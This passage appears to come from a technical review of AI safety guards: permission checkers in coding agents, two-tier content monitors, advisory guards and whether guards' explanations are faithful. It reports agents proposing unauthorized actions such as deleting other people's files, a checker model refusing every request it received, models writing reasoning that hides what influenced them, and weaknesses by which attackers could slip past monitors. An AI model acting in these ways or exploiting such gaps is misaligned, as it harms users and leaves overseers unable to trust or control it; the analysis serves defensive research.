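If most misses come from misjudged consent, the user's request may not contain enough information for either path to judge it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built a test for this situation, with 128 requests whose purpose is clear but whose limits are not, and used it for the first independent evaluation of auto mode.

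In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests through Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The requests included canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old branches. Claude Code and Qwen Code both use a short first check, then a reasoning step for anything the first check doesn't allow.

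Claude Code's checker, by then running on Claude Sonnet 5, approved 13 of the 24 unauthorized actions and blocked 19 of the 52 authorized ones. Codex approved 78 of 84 unauthorized actions, and Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. None of the three blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

Those numbers measure something different from Anthropic's 17 percent, though they look far worse. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The benchmark's answer key allows only the user's own. The agent proposed to delete another person's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 unauthorized actions across the three products, 132 broke rules like this one that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. A checker could have learned these rules only by asking.

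The team then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. It submitted the same recorded actions to the checkers again:

| Checker | Unauthorized actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
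| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Changing the decision rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas adding sentences that stated the limits reduced both. Those sentences came from the answer key, so the results show what the checkers can do with perfect instructions, and real users will write vaguer ones. The added sentences also helped the agents, which proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs covering all the tasks.

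In this table, the original figure for Claude Code is 67 percent, but the checker approved only 13 of the same 24 actions (54 percent) in the first run and 10 in a third. With so few actions and so much variation between runs, a difference of a few misses means little.

Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as Claude Code's checker. It refused to answer all 197 requests for second-stage reasoning. Claude Code blocks an action if the checker returns no verdict, so it blocked every action the fast stage flagged, accidentally applying the "fast path decides" rule. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

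The default for a missing verdict is therefore itself a decision rule. Under Claude Code's default, the fast path decides the case. NVIDIA's sample program would release it, because the program returns "safe" when it finds no label.

A miss by the checker causes harm only if the agent proposes something dangerous. In the same experiment, each agent also worked through 244 cases in which an attacker had planted instructions, and none of the actions the team recorded in those cases was unauthorized. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a later Anthropic report in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, but he wants more independent confirmation. The report's figure covers the agent and its checks together, so it doesn't show how many attacks the checker stopped.

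### A fast path that can only pause

OpenAI lets its fast classifiers do less. The GPT-5.6 system card, a safety report that accompanies the model, describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations while it writes an answer. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops showing the answer to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the rest, and otherwise the answer continues. OpenAI uses this for higher-risk cases on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

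The fast path can pause an answer while the slow path decides whether to block it. The final outcome still follows the "both must agree" rule, but a false alarm now causes a short wait instead of a refusal, so OpenAI can make the fast path much more sensitive. The pause also keeps the user from reading the harmful part of an answer before the slow check finishes.

A separate monitor for GPT-6 Astra runs while the agent works, without such a pause at the start. It checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor steps in. When it detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user then reads an explanation and decides whether the agent may continue.

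For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI also runs a two-tier monitor on every conversation. The first tier is a fast classifier that decides only whether the conversation is about one of these subjects. The second is a reasoning model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, that classifies the content using a detailed list of threats and blocks content in the high-risk categories. When the second tier clears a conversation about brewing yeast, the two tiers don't disagree, because the first never classified it as dangerous.

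OpenAI published results for each tier of the biology monitor in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent:

| Tier | Task | Recall | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Is this dangerous biology? | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI had set the first tier's threshold to catch at least 95 percent of biology content in test data that resembled ordinary traffic. The second tier's test was deliberately hard, with jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, as well as borderline cases. Biology experts labeled each example. The two tests were so different that multiplying their recall figures, which gives about 80 percent, would be an unreliable estimate of the whole monitor's recall. OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5 and repeated the figures in that model's system card.

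For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports recall only for the two tiers combined, again on difficult examples. The monitor caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of cybersecurity cases. OpenAI doesn't report the false positive rate, so outsiders can't calculate a break-even point like the one for auto mode.

The same results do offer evidence on the "either can block" rule, because the monitor checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. In biology, it caught 87.7 percent of harmful prompts and 89.7 percent of harmful answers. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, combining them cut the misses to about 5 percent. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, both would have missed only 1.3 percent of cases. In cybersecurity, the answer check caught 79.8 percent alone and 80.6 percent combined with the prompt check, so the prompt check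 added almost nothing. A second check is of little use under any rule if it misses the same cases as the first.

The rule also determines how many paths an attacker has to fool. Under "either can block", the attacker has to fool both, while under "both must agree", fooling one is enough. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says an attacker would have to get past the model's own refusals and every layer of monitoring. That holds for the model and the monitor, since either can stop a harmful answer, but not for the layers within the monitor, because a request that the topic classifier doesn't recognize as biology never reaches the reasoning model.

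OpenAI has since reduced this weakness. For the two GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers, the first tier now consists of several classifiers, some based on the model's activations and others from earlier releases. A flag from any one of them sends the conversation to the reasoning model, so an attacker has to get past all of them to avoid the second tier. The first tier follows the "either" rule, while the monitor as a whole still requires both tiers to agree.

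### Where false alarms drive people away

The break-even calculation assumes that each wrongful block does the same harm. But people who meet too many of them may turn the safeguard off, and then it catches nothing. Anthropic's fast filter alone misses 6.6 percent of overeager actions, compared with 17 percent for the full cascade. Suppose a share *q* of the dangerous actions comes from users who have switched the filter off because of its false alarms but would have kept the cascade. The filter's overall miss rate is then 0.066 × (1 − *q*) + *q*, which reaches 17 percent when *q* is about 0.11. If *q* is higher than that, or more than about one in nine dangerous actions, the stricter rule of using the filter alone misses more than the cascade does.

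OpenAI has evidence that developers do this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Codex asked for permission too often, some users switched to a mode with no restrictions. Others wrote rules that approved whole classes of commands in advance, and a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python".

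OpenAI's replacement for those prompts uses the same rule as auto mode, but its fast path is a sandbox rather than a model. Codex runs most commands in this isolated area, which has fixed limits on files and network access. If a command needs to leave the sandbox, a second agent reasons about whether to allow it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 reached this reviewer and would otherwise have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and asked the user in three.

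The reviewer thus overturned about 99 percent of the sandbox's stops. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions. That figure isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83 percent, because Anthropic's test used real incidents. In tests by Yang's team, the Codex reviewer approved a larger share of unauthorized actions than Claude Code's did. The Codex reviewer can't review anything the agent does inside the sandbox, which is the usual weakness of a cascade, but here the sandbox itself limits the damage.

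False alarms are also a problem for chatbots. Anthropic's earlier classifiers for weapons-related content blocked an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by 23 percent. Cunningham and colleagues say the refusals and added costs limited how widely the company could use them. If 0.38 percent is already a problem, a fast filter that blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions could not be used alone in a popular product.

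### Where a miss can't be undone

The stricter rules are easier to justify for harm on the scale of a biological weapon, because a miss could be so damaging. If a fast flag alone is enough to block, the slow path can't overturn a correct warning. OpenAI accepted a monitor that was wrong about a third of the time when it flagged a difficult biology prompt, and said it had prioritized recall over some safe uses.

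The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested the newer safeguards. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the protected model refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent. That is 16.7 percentage points fewer misses and 3.7 points more wrongful refusals. If one request in 1,000 deserves refusal, the same break-even formula favors the stricter system as long as a miss does more harm than about 220 wrongful refusals. Useful help with a biological weapon would easily do more harm than that, but many of the requests in such a test are less serious, so the average miss may not.

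Strict blocking is hardest on people with a legitimate need for dangerous information. Security researchers, for example, often have to write code that exploits a flaw to show that the flaw is real. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92 percent under the looser settings that OpenAI gives to verified defenders. Verifying users lets OpenAI allow this work while keeping a strict rule for everyone else. It also uses information that neither the fast classifier nor its slower counterpart can get from the text of a request.

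### Advice instead of a gate

A guard can advise the main model instead of blocking requests. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard, GuardAdvisor, which labels the user's request and writes a short explanation. If GuardAdvisor flags no concerns, the main model gets the request unchanged. Otherwise, the system puts the explanation in front of the request, and the main model decides how to answer under its own rules.

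Giving the main model the guard's advice, instead of letting the guard block requests, is most useful when the guard is stricter than the product it protects. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for creative writing that a blocking guard would have refused. With the advice placed before the request, the main model writes a romantic scene that isn't explicit. In another example, the advice labels a question about reproductive health as educational, and the model gives a factual answer. A false alarm may then make an answer more cautious, but it doesn't automatically cause a refusal.

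GuardAdvisor was right on 95.1 percent of harmless requests and 86.0 percent of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 96.1 percent of the harmful requests but cleared only 57.1 percent of the harmless ones. If GuardAdvisor decided which requests to block, it would miss about one harmful request in seven, but if it only advised the main model, that model might still refuse those requests because of its own safety training.

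The evidence that advice improves answers comes from harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini answered better with GuardAdvisor's advice than without it in 63 percent of comparisons on requests with typos or slang, and in 69 percent on requests for things that a language model can't know or do. Advice from a more general model could make answers worse. When GPT-4o wrote the advice for requests with typos or slang, the advised answer won 39 percent of comparisons and the original won 59 percent.

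Huang and colleagues didn't include harmful requests in these comparisons, so they can't show how often the main model follows a correct warning. A jailbreak that has already worked on the main model might also cause it to ignore the advice. Advice is therefore a poor substitute for a gate against determined attackers, but a reasonable choice for borderline requests where the worst outcome is an unsuitable answer.

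Advice adds little delay when flagged requests are rare. The team estimated that it would increase the average response time by 2 to 3 percent if one request in 1,000 were harmful, and by 8 to 10 percent if one in 10 were. At one in 1,000, nearly all of the extra time comes from GuardAdvisor's check, which runs on every request. At one in 10, most of it comes from flagged requests, which the main model has to answer a second time with GuardAdvisor's explanation attached. GuardAdvisor writes that explanation after choosing its label.

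## Whether an explanation written afterwards describes the fast verdict

GuardAdvisor and YuFeng-XGuard both choose a label before they explain it, so the explanation can't have caused the label, though it may still accurately describe what did. For example, a user might write, "My landlord changed the locks. How do I pick a lock to get my things out?" The fast path flags the request, and the explanation given is that lock-picking instructions could help a burglar. The guard may well have flagged the request for that reason. Or it may have reacted to "landlord", because that word appeared in many of its training examples about harassment, and then produced a sensible sentence about locks.

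### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to stop conflating *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, with *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. One of their examples is a component that learns from written explanations and generates text about a decision after the model has made it. This text is likely to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

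Careful reading doesn't reveal whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to tell wouldn't need the explanation. Unfaithful explanations can also help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights didn't reflect how the model made its decisions. So the relabeling experiment with GuardReasoner's explanations can't show that those explanations were faithful.

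Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it always leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. A guard might reliably name the phrase that made it flag a simple threat but be unreliable on a long jailbreak.

### What YuFeng-XGuard's training rewards

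For each training example, *YuFeng-XGuard* maximizes the sum of two terms:

$$\log P(\text{label} \mid \text{input}) + \log P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{label}, \text{input})$$

The first term rises when the model gives more probability to the correct label. The second rises when the model, given the input and that label, gives more probability to the explanation in the training data. Larger models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those labels and explanations, so the guard learns to imitate another model's reasons.

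In the second term, the label is already fixed, so the guard learns to explain why the label is right rather than what made the guard choose it. With enough capacity, two separate models could score as well on the objective as a single guard. One would output only the label, and the other would receive the input and the label and write the explanation, with no access to the first model's internal computation. A high score therefore isn't evidence that the explanation describes how the guard chose the label.

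The explanation can also dominate the sum because it is so much longer. Raising the probability of each token in a 100-token explanation from 0.55 to 0.61 adds about 10, while raising the label's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only about 0.7. Training can thus gain far more from wording that resembles the examples than from a better label. (The University of Arizona team behind the dual-hypothesis guard was worried about this imbalance in ordinary training, and averaged the loss separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts of the output.)

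Alibaba's team argues that joint training "implicitly" guides the model towards classifications that it can coherently justify. This is plausible because the classification and explanation terms adjust the same weights. A guard that learns to explain why a mousetrap advertisement breaks a wildlife rule may also get better at detecting the weasel in the advertisement. But during this stage of training, the explanation always follows the correct label from the data, whatever label the model would have chosen. The explanation term can therefore influence the model's choice only indirectly, through the shared weights. A comparison with the same model trained on the labels alone would show how large that influence is.

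Even if the team is right, the model may be able to justify a label without having used that justification to choose it. A reasonable argument supports each of the two labels for the landlord's lock. Steering the guard towards labels it can justify would make its explanations more plausible, but it wouldn't show which consideration decided the label.

A related problem can arise in training data for custom rules, where a model that writes a new rule and a judgment in one pass may make the judgment fit a badly written rule. Alibaba's team therefore generated the judgment again in a separate pass, which received only the text and the rule. The finished guard still produces its verdict and explanation in one continuous output.

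A faithful explanation is still possible, because the model can draw on internal states stored when it processed the input, including states that helped produce the label. But the training objective doesn't reward the model for using those states to report how it chose the label.

### Forcing the opposite label

Because YuFeng-XGuard's verdict is a single token, anyone who runs the model can replace it. Suppose the guard labels the landlord request as a physical security risk. An experimenter changes that label to "safe" and lets the model continue, and it writes that the user has been shut out of their home and wants to recover their own belongings. If this explanation is as fluent and specific as the original, neither helps much in finding out why the guard chose the first label, because the model can produce an equally good explanation for either label.

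To measure this, the experimenter could show readers both explanations in random order and ask which label the guard gave. But readers can also guess the label from the request. If they are right 85 percent of the time with the request alone and 87 percent with the explanations added, the explanations improve accuracy by only two percentage points.

A poor explanation for the forced label would be harder to interpret. If the request is for bomb-making instructions, a defense of "safe" will probably be weak, but perhaps only because "safe" is hard to defend. The original explanation could still misstate what triggered the flag. So the forced-label test can't confirm an explanation, but it can count against one, which meets the requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a check must be able to refute the explanation it examines.

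Nobody seems to have published this test for a current guard model. The closest version comes from Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They took 100 tweets and had GPT-3 explain why each one was hateful, and separately why it wasn't. They then recruited 2,400 people, each of whom rated tweets or explanations in one round of the survey. All ratings ran from 1 to 5:

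| | Tweets labeled not hateful | Tweets labeled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of the case for "hateful" | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Persuasiveness of the case for "not hateful" | 3.03 | 2.33 |
| Hatefulness of the tweet, no explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Hatefulness after the case for "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Hatefulness after the case for "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |

On the tweets that weren't hateful, raters found the case for the wrong label more persuasive than the case for the right one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the slurs in some of those tweets, which made innocent readings harder to defend. On the hateful tweets, the case for the wrong label was clearly weaker, but it still lowered the hatefulness ratings.

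The explanations led raters to misclassify roughly 20 percent of the tweets, judged by the ratings other people gave without explanations. Since each tweet had only three ratings per condition, some of those differences would have happened by chance. GPT-3 is also very weak by current standards, and it never gave its own verdict in this experiment. The results show that a model can argue convincingly for either label, which is only half of what the forced-label test is about.

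Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether language models notice when they are asked to explain a choice they didn't make. Fifteen models each chose the better of two chatbot answers. Wu then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other answer and asked for its reasons. When the model's original reasoning was still in its context, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. In a second version, the models had first given only a label, as a fast classifier does. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still caught nearly every false claim.

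In Wu's experiment, the model could still check its original label. A forced label removes that evidence, so the model would have to notice from its internal states that the label isn't its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that some models can do this to a limited extent. The experimenters inserted a word that Claude Opus 4.1 hadn't chosen into its answer. When asked about it, the model usually said the word was an accident. When the experimenters also added the internal pattern for that word to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the word didn't have this effect.

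The first result is encouraging because it means later text can depend on what the model was about to do. The second shows that this access is limited, since the model correctly detected that the word matched its earlier state but then gave a false reason. A guard might similarly recognize its own label but be wrong about where the label came from.

### Changing the input

Other tests keep the label the same and change the request. In an *erasure* test, the experimenter removes whatever the explanation cites and runs the fast path again. If the explanation of the landlord verdict cites "pick a lock", the experimenter deletes that phrase or replaces it with "call a locksmith". If the guard still flags the request, something else was enough to trigger it. The experimenter can also delete words that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the verdict stays the same.

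A counterfactual edit can reveal causes that the explanation leaves out. The experimenter changes "landlord" to "roommate" and keeps everything else the same. If the verdict changes to "safe", the word mattered, and an explanation that mentions only lock-picking has omitted it. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) automated this by inserting words that changed a model's prediction and checking whether its new explanation mentioned them. The test only finds causes that someone thinks to try, so a guard that passes when "landlord" is changed may still fail when a spelling mistake is added.

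In a third test, called *forward simulation*, one reader uses the explanation to predict the guard's verdicts on new requests, such as one from a locksmith's apprentice. A second reader makes the same predictions without the explanation. This comparison is essential because many verdicts are easy to guess. If the first reader is right 78 percent of the time and the second 75 percent, the explanation has raised accuracy by three percentage points. A good result means that the explanation helps predict what the guard will do, but it doesn't prove that the explanation describes the guard's internal process.

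An experimenter can also ask the model to propose a small edit that would reverse its verdict, then make the edit and submit the new text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the new text should be submitted in a fresh context, because seeing the first verdict may bias the model. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that models' predictions on the edited text often didn't match the result their edits were meant to produce.

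*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' edits more often changed the models' own decisions. Basing the edits on a rationale from the model made them smaller and closer to the evidence that people would choose, but also less faithful. A developer who judged the two prompts by how sensible the edits looked would have picked the one that produced less faithful edits.

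### The phrases that ARBITER cites

ARBITER, the dual-hypothesis guard, is one of the few guards whose developers have published an erasure test. When it labels a request unsafe, it also lists the exact words or phrases that make the request unsafe. For *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (July 2026), the Arizona team took unsafe requests that ARBITER had labeled correctly, deleted the first phrase on its list, then the first two, the first three and finally all of them, and ran the guard again each time. The measure is *comprehensiveness*, the average fall in the probability of "unsafe":

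$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i^{\text{original}} - p_i^{\text{after deletion}}\right)$$

These are the average probabilities of "unsafe" for the three versions of ARBITER, each tested on the same kind of data that it was trained on:

| Data | Original request | One phrase deleted | Two deleted | Three deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
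| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The team also tested each version on the other two datasets. Over all nine combinations, deleting every cited phrase lowered the probability by 0.44 to 0.81. The average fall over the four deletion steps and nine combinations was 0.53.

ARBITER's verdicts clearly depend on the phrases it cites, which is more than most developers have shown about their guards' explanations. But a list of phrases from another source might have passed the same deletion test. If someone deletes "build a bomb" from "How do I build a bomb?", any competent guard should become less confident that the request is unsafe, even if its own explanation had cited something else. ARBITER learned to pick its phrases from annotated examples of what makes a request unsafe, so its list may simply match what people would choose.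 A fairer test would also delete random phrases of the same length and phrases cited by a different guard, then check whether deleting ARBITER's own phrases reduced its confidence the most.

The WildGuardMix result also leaves a lot unexplained, because the average probability of "unsafe" was still 0.56 after every cited phrase was removed. If most of the individual probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the guard would still flag more than half of these requests. Either the list of cited phrases was incomplete or the rest of the request was enough to reveal the harmful purpose, as may happen with a long jailbreak.

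The test included only correct flags, not false alarms, which are the cases where a user most needs to know what triggered the guard. The results also cover only the list of phrases, so they don't show whether the arguments ARBITER writes before its verdict are faithful.

### LR-GUARD's reconstructed reasoning

The Arizona team checked LR-GUARD's reconstructed text mainly by comparing it with the reasoning that ARBITER, its teacher, wrote about the same request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports an average similarity in meaning between 0.83 and 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. One annotator also read 100 examples and found that the reconstruction kept the sense of ARBITER's case for "safe" in 89, its case for "unsafe" in 95 and its deliberation in 84. It kept all three in only 72.

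These scores show that LR-GUARD can produce text like ARBITER's, but not that the text describes LR-GUARD's own verdict. The two guards are different models that can reach the same label for different reasons, and sometimes reach different labels. Suppose LR-GUARD flags the landlord request because of the word "landlord", while ARBITER's reasoning is about burglary. A reconstruction about burglary would get a high similarity score but be wrong about why LR-GUARD flagged the request.

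The added weights that write the text can also use the stored states for the request. They might therefore imitate ARBITER's reasoning well from the request alone, while barely using the vectors that are supposed to contain LR-GUARD's reasoning. Replacing those vectors with ones from another request and then reconstructing the text would show how much the text depends on them.

The team made such a replacement, but measured its effect on the verdict instead of the text. It swapped the internal states at all 32 reasoning positions with those from another request of similar length that the guard had classified correctly. When the other request had the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the right answer, so these states influence the verdict.

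If the other request had the same label, however, the guard's confidence in the right answer rose on average. For example, the guard might judge a request about explosives using the reasoning states from a request about credit card fraud. If the original states contained reasoning specific to explosives, replacing them should lower that confidence somewhat. The increase suggests that the states carry something more like a general signal for "safe" or "unsafe", though it may also have occurred because the team chose replacements from correctly classified requests. A two- or three-sentence explanation based on the details of the case might therefore include much that played no part in the verdict.

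### Reasons that models leave out

General-purpose language models can also write explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

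Two years later, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied a similar test to models trained to reason at length. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

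People can also leave out what influenced a choice when they explain it afterwards. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu recounts, they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

In some models, information that has no visible effect on the verdict can still shape the explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five small open models labels, some of them false, and asked them to judge and explain. Even when the label left a model's verdict unchanged, the explanation often differed greatly from the one the model had written without a label. In these cases, Mistral-7B scored about 0.43 on a measure of how far the wording echoed the label, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.25 and 0.35, and the other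 three scored 0.10 or less.

A frank explanation isn't a sign of good judgment either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models guessed which text a teenager had written and then explained their mistakes. One model used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other, and its guesses also depended most on stereotypes. Its diagnosis may have been correct, but the model gave it after learning that its guesses were wrong, when stereotypes were easy to blame.

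### When the reasoning comes first

Reasoning written before the verdict can affect it. In Chegini and colleagues' example of the vague greeting, the written reason was a bad one, but it helped produce the "unsafe" verdict.

But reasoning that comes before the answer can still justify a decision the model has already made. Ri and colleagues and Na both found signs of this when they trained probes on models' internal states. Turpin's team and Anthropic also tested reasoning that came before the answer, and it still left out what had influenced the model. For ARBITER, two annotators read the reasoning for 200 requests and judged that it agreed with the label that followed only about 85 percent of the time. Some of the rest may have been unfinished, because the team limited its training deliberations to 40 tokens.

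The largest recent test of reasoning written before the answer is *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which gave 12 open models 7,186 problems in fields such as mathematics, law and code. Each model first solved a problem normally. The researchers then started the model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer and let the model continue. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it met two conditions. First, in both outputs, the answer had to follow from the reasoning or the model had to explain openly why it had changed course. Second, the planted argument had to change either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer.

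By this standard, 49.7 percent of the outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent. The definition also counts a model as unfaithful if it spots the planted error, corrects it and returns to its original answer, since the argument didn't change that answer. This seems too harsh, because a guard should be able to resist a bad argument. The inconsistent outputs are more serious, because in a guard the text would contradict the label.

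After controlling for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues also found that the link between accuracy and faithfulness was weak and not statistically significant. In some model families, reinforcement learning after ordinary training lowered faithfulness even though accuracy stayed high. Guard developers use similar training. The extra training that improved YuFeng-XGuard's labels when it explained first may therefore have made its explanations no more faithful, or even less faithful.

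An operator can reverse the forced-label test for these guards. The operator replaces the reasoning with an argument for the opposite label and checks whether the verdict changes to match, instead of replacing the label and reading the new explanation. If the verdict rarely changes, the reasoning has little influence on it, wherever the reasoning appears in the output.

### What an unfaithful explanation costs

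Someone who appeals a decision will usually argue against the reason they were given. If that reason wasn't what triggered the guard, they can win the argument and still have their text blocked. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) measured something similar for models that decide whether a patient can join a clinical trial. The researchers changed patients' records so that the stated grounds for rejection no longer applied, and used another model to discard records that the changes had made contradictory. The verdict then changed in only 48.9 to 65.0 percent of cases, depending on the system. Some of the stated grounds may have been real but incomplete, though this would make little difference to a patient who was still rejected.

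Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that an explanation can help people decide what to do even if it may not be faithful. The same numbers partly support this, because correcting the stated problem worked about half the time or more. That might be enough for a user who wants to rephrase a blocked question, but someone who has lost an account needs to know what the decision was actually based on.

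In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act gives some users a legal right to reasons. It applies to hosting services, which store information that users supply, such as social networks and online marketplaces. A provider must give a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a user's content, restricts payments, or suspends a service or an account because the content is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. There are exceptions, such as deceptive high-volume commercial content. Article 17 probably doesn't cover a chatbot's refusal to answer or a blocked command in a coding tool, unless the service also hosts the user's content and restricts it in one of these ways.

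The statement must include the "facts and circumstances relied on" in the decision and, where relevant, information about the use of automated tools. If the content broke the provider's terms, the statement must also identify the term and explain why the content violates it. "Relied on" refers to the actual basis of the decision, so a persuasive paragraph that a model writes afterwards may not meet the requirement. A platform that uses YuFeng-XGuard could report the risk category, its probability and the threshold, which determined the label. It could present the generated paragraph separately, as an argument for the decision.

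An auditor who relies on explanations may overlook a bias. Suppose a guard flags 6 percent of harmless messages in one dialect and 3 percent in another, and every explanation cites rudeness. The auditor won't find the problem by reading the explanations, but will find it by rewriting the same messages in the other dialect and running the guard again. Auditors can also be persuaded by what they read, as the raters in the tweet experiment were. When Wang and colleagues showed people the explanations for both labels side by side, average ratings of hatefulness stayed within 0.15 points of those given without an explanation. An auditor could therefore ask for the forced-label explanation along with the original.

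A wrong explanation leads a developer to the wrong repair. This may have happened when Anthropic tried and failed to fix the consent errors of Claude Code's classifier by changing its prompt. One of several possible reasons for the failure is that the written argument about consent wasn't what had decided those cases.

The fast path runs quickly enough to test directly. The landlord request has 16 words, so running the label-only guard from ARBITER's speed comparison once with each word deleted would take about one second. This would show which words change the verdict when removed. It would miss the effects of combinations of words, and some of the altered sentences would be unnatural, but if removing "landlord" changes the verdict and removing "lock" doesn't, the developer knows not to trust an explanation about burglary.

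## Training the two paths to agree

Developers can also train a guard's two paths to conflict less often. Several teams have done this since early 2025, and their guards usually became slightly more accurate. But the paths can also agree more often by making the same mistakes.

### Recognizing harm and then allowing it

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's email account. The guard writes that this would be unauthorized access, which the policy forbids, and then outputs "safe". Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) call this text-label contradiction *under-enforcement* in *ConsisGuard*. They call the opposite contradiction, where the reasoning supports allowing a text but the label is "unsafe", *over-enforcement*.

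The paper plots how often each failure occurs but gives no rates in its text. It reports that a guard given ordinary training on written reasoning showed both failures, that training on more consistent reasoning reduced them, and that the full ConsisGuard method reduced them further.

To find contradictions, the team had a language model score from 1 to 10 how well each label followed from the reasoning. They also instructed the model to deduct points if the reasoning overlooked context and misjudged the text, so a wrong label could lower the score even when it followed from the reasoning. The team found that outputs with lower consistency scores had less accurate labels, but this scoring rule partly guarantees that result.

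ConsisGuard's training has two parts. First, DeepSeek-R1 receives the policy, a text and the correct label, and writes reasoning that leads to the label. The judge scores whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the label follows from it. The team discards low-scoring examples and trains the guard on the rest.

The second part adds a penalty based on the guard's internal activity. The team identified the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that matter most for writing the reasoning, and those that matter most for choosing the label. Adding up the average activations in each group gives one vector for reasoning and one for the label. The team also computed reference vectors from highly consistent examples. If *e*<sub>R</sub> and *e*<sub>Y</sub> are the differences between the guard's two vectors and their references, the penalty is

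$$\mathcal{L}_{fc} = \|e_R\|^2 + \|e_Y\|^2 + \eta\,\|e_Y - e_R\|^2$$

The first two terms penalize each vector for moving away from its reference. The last term adds a penalty, weighted by η, if the two vectors move in different ways. The formula doesn't compare the words of the reasoning with the label, so it discourages contradictions only indirectly.

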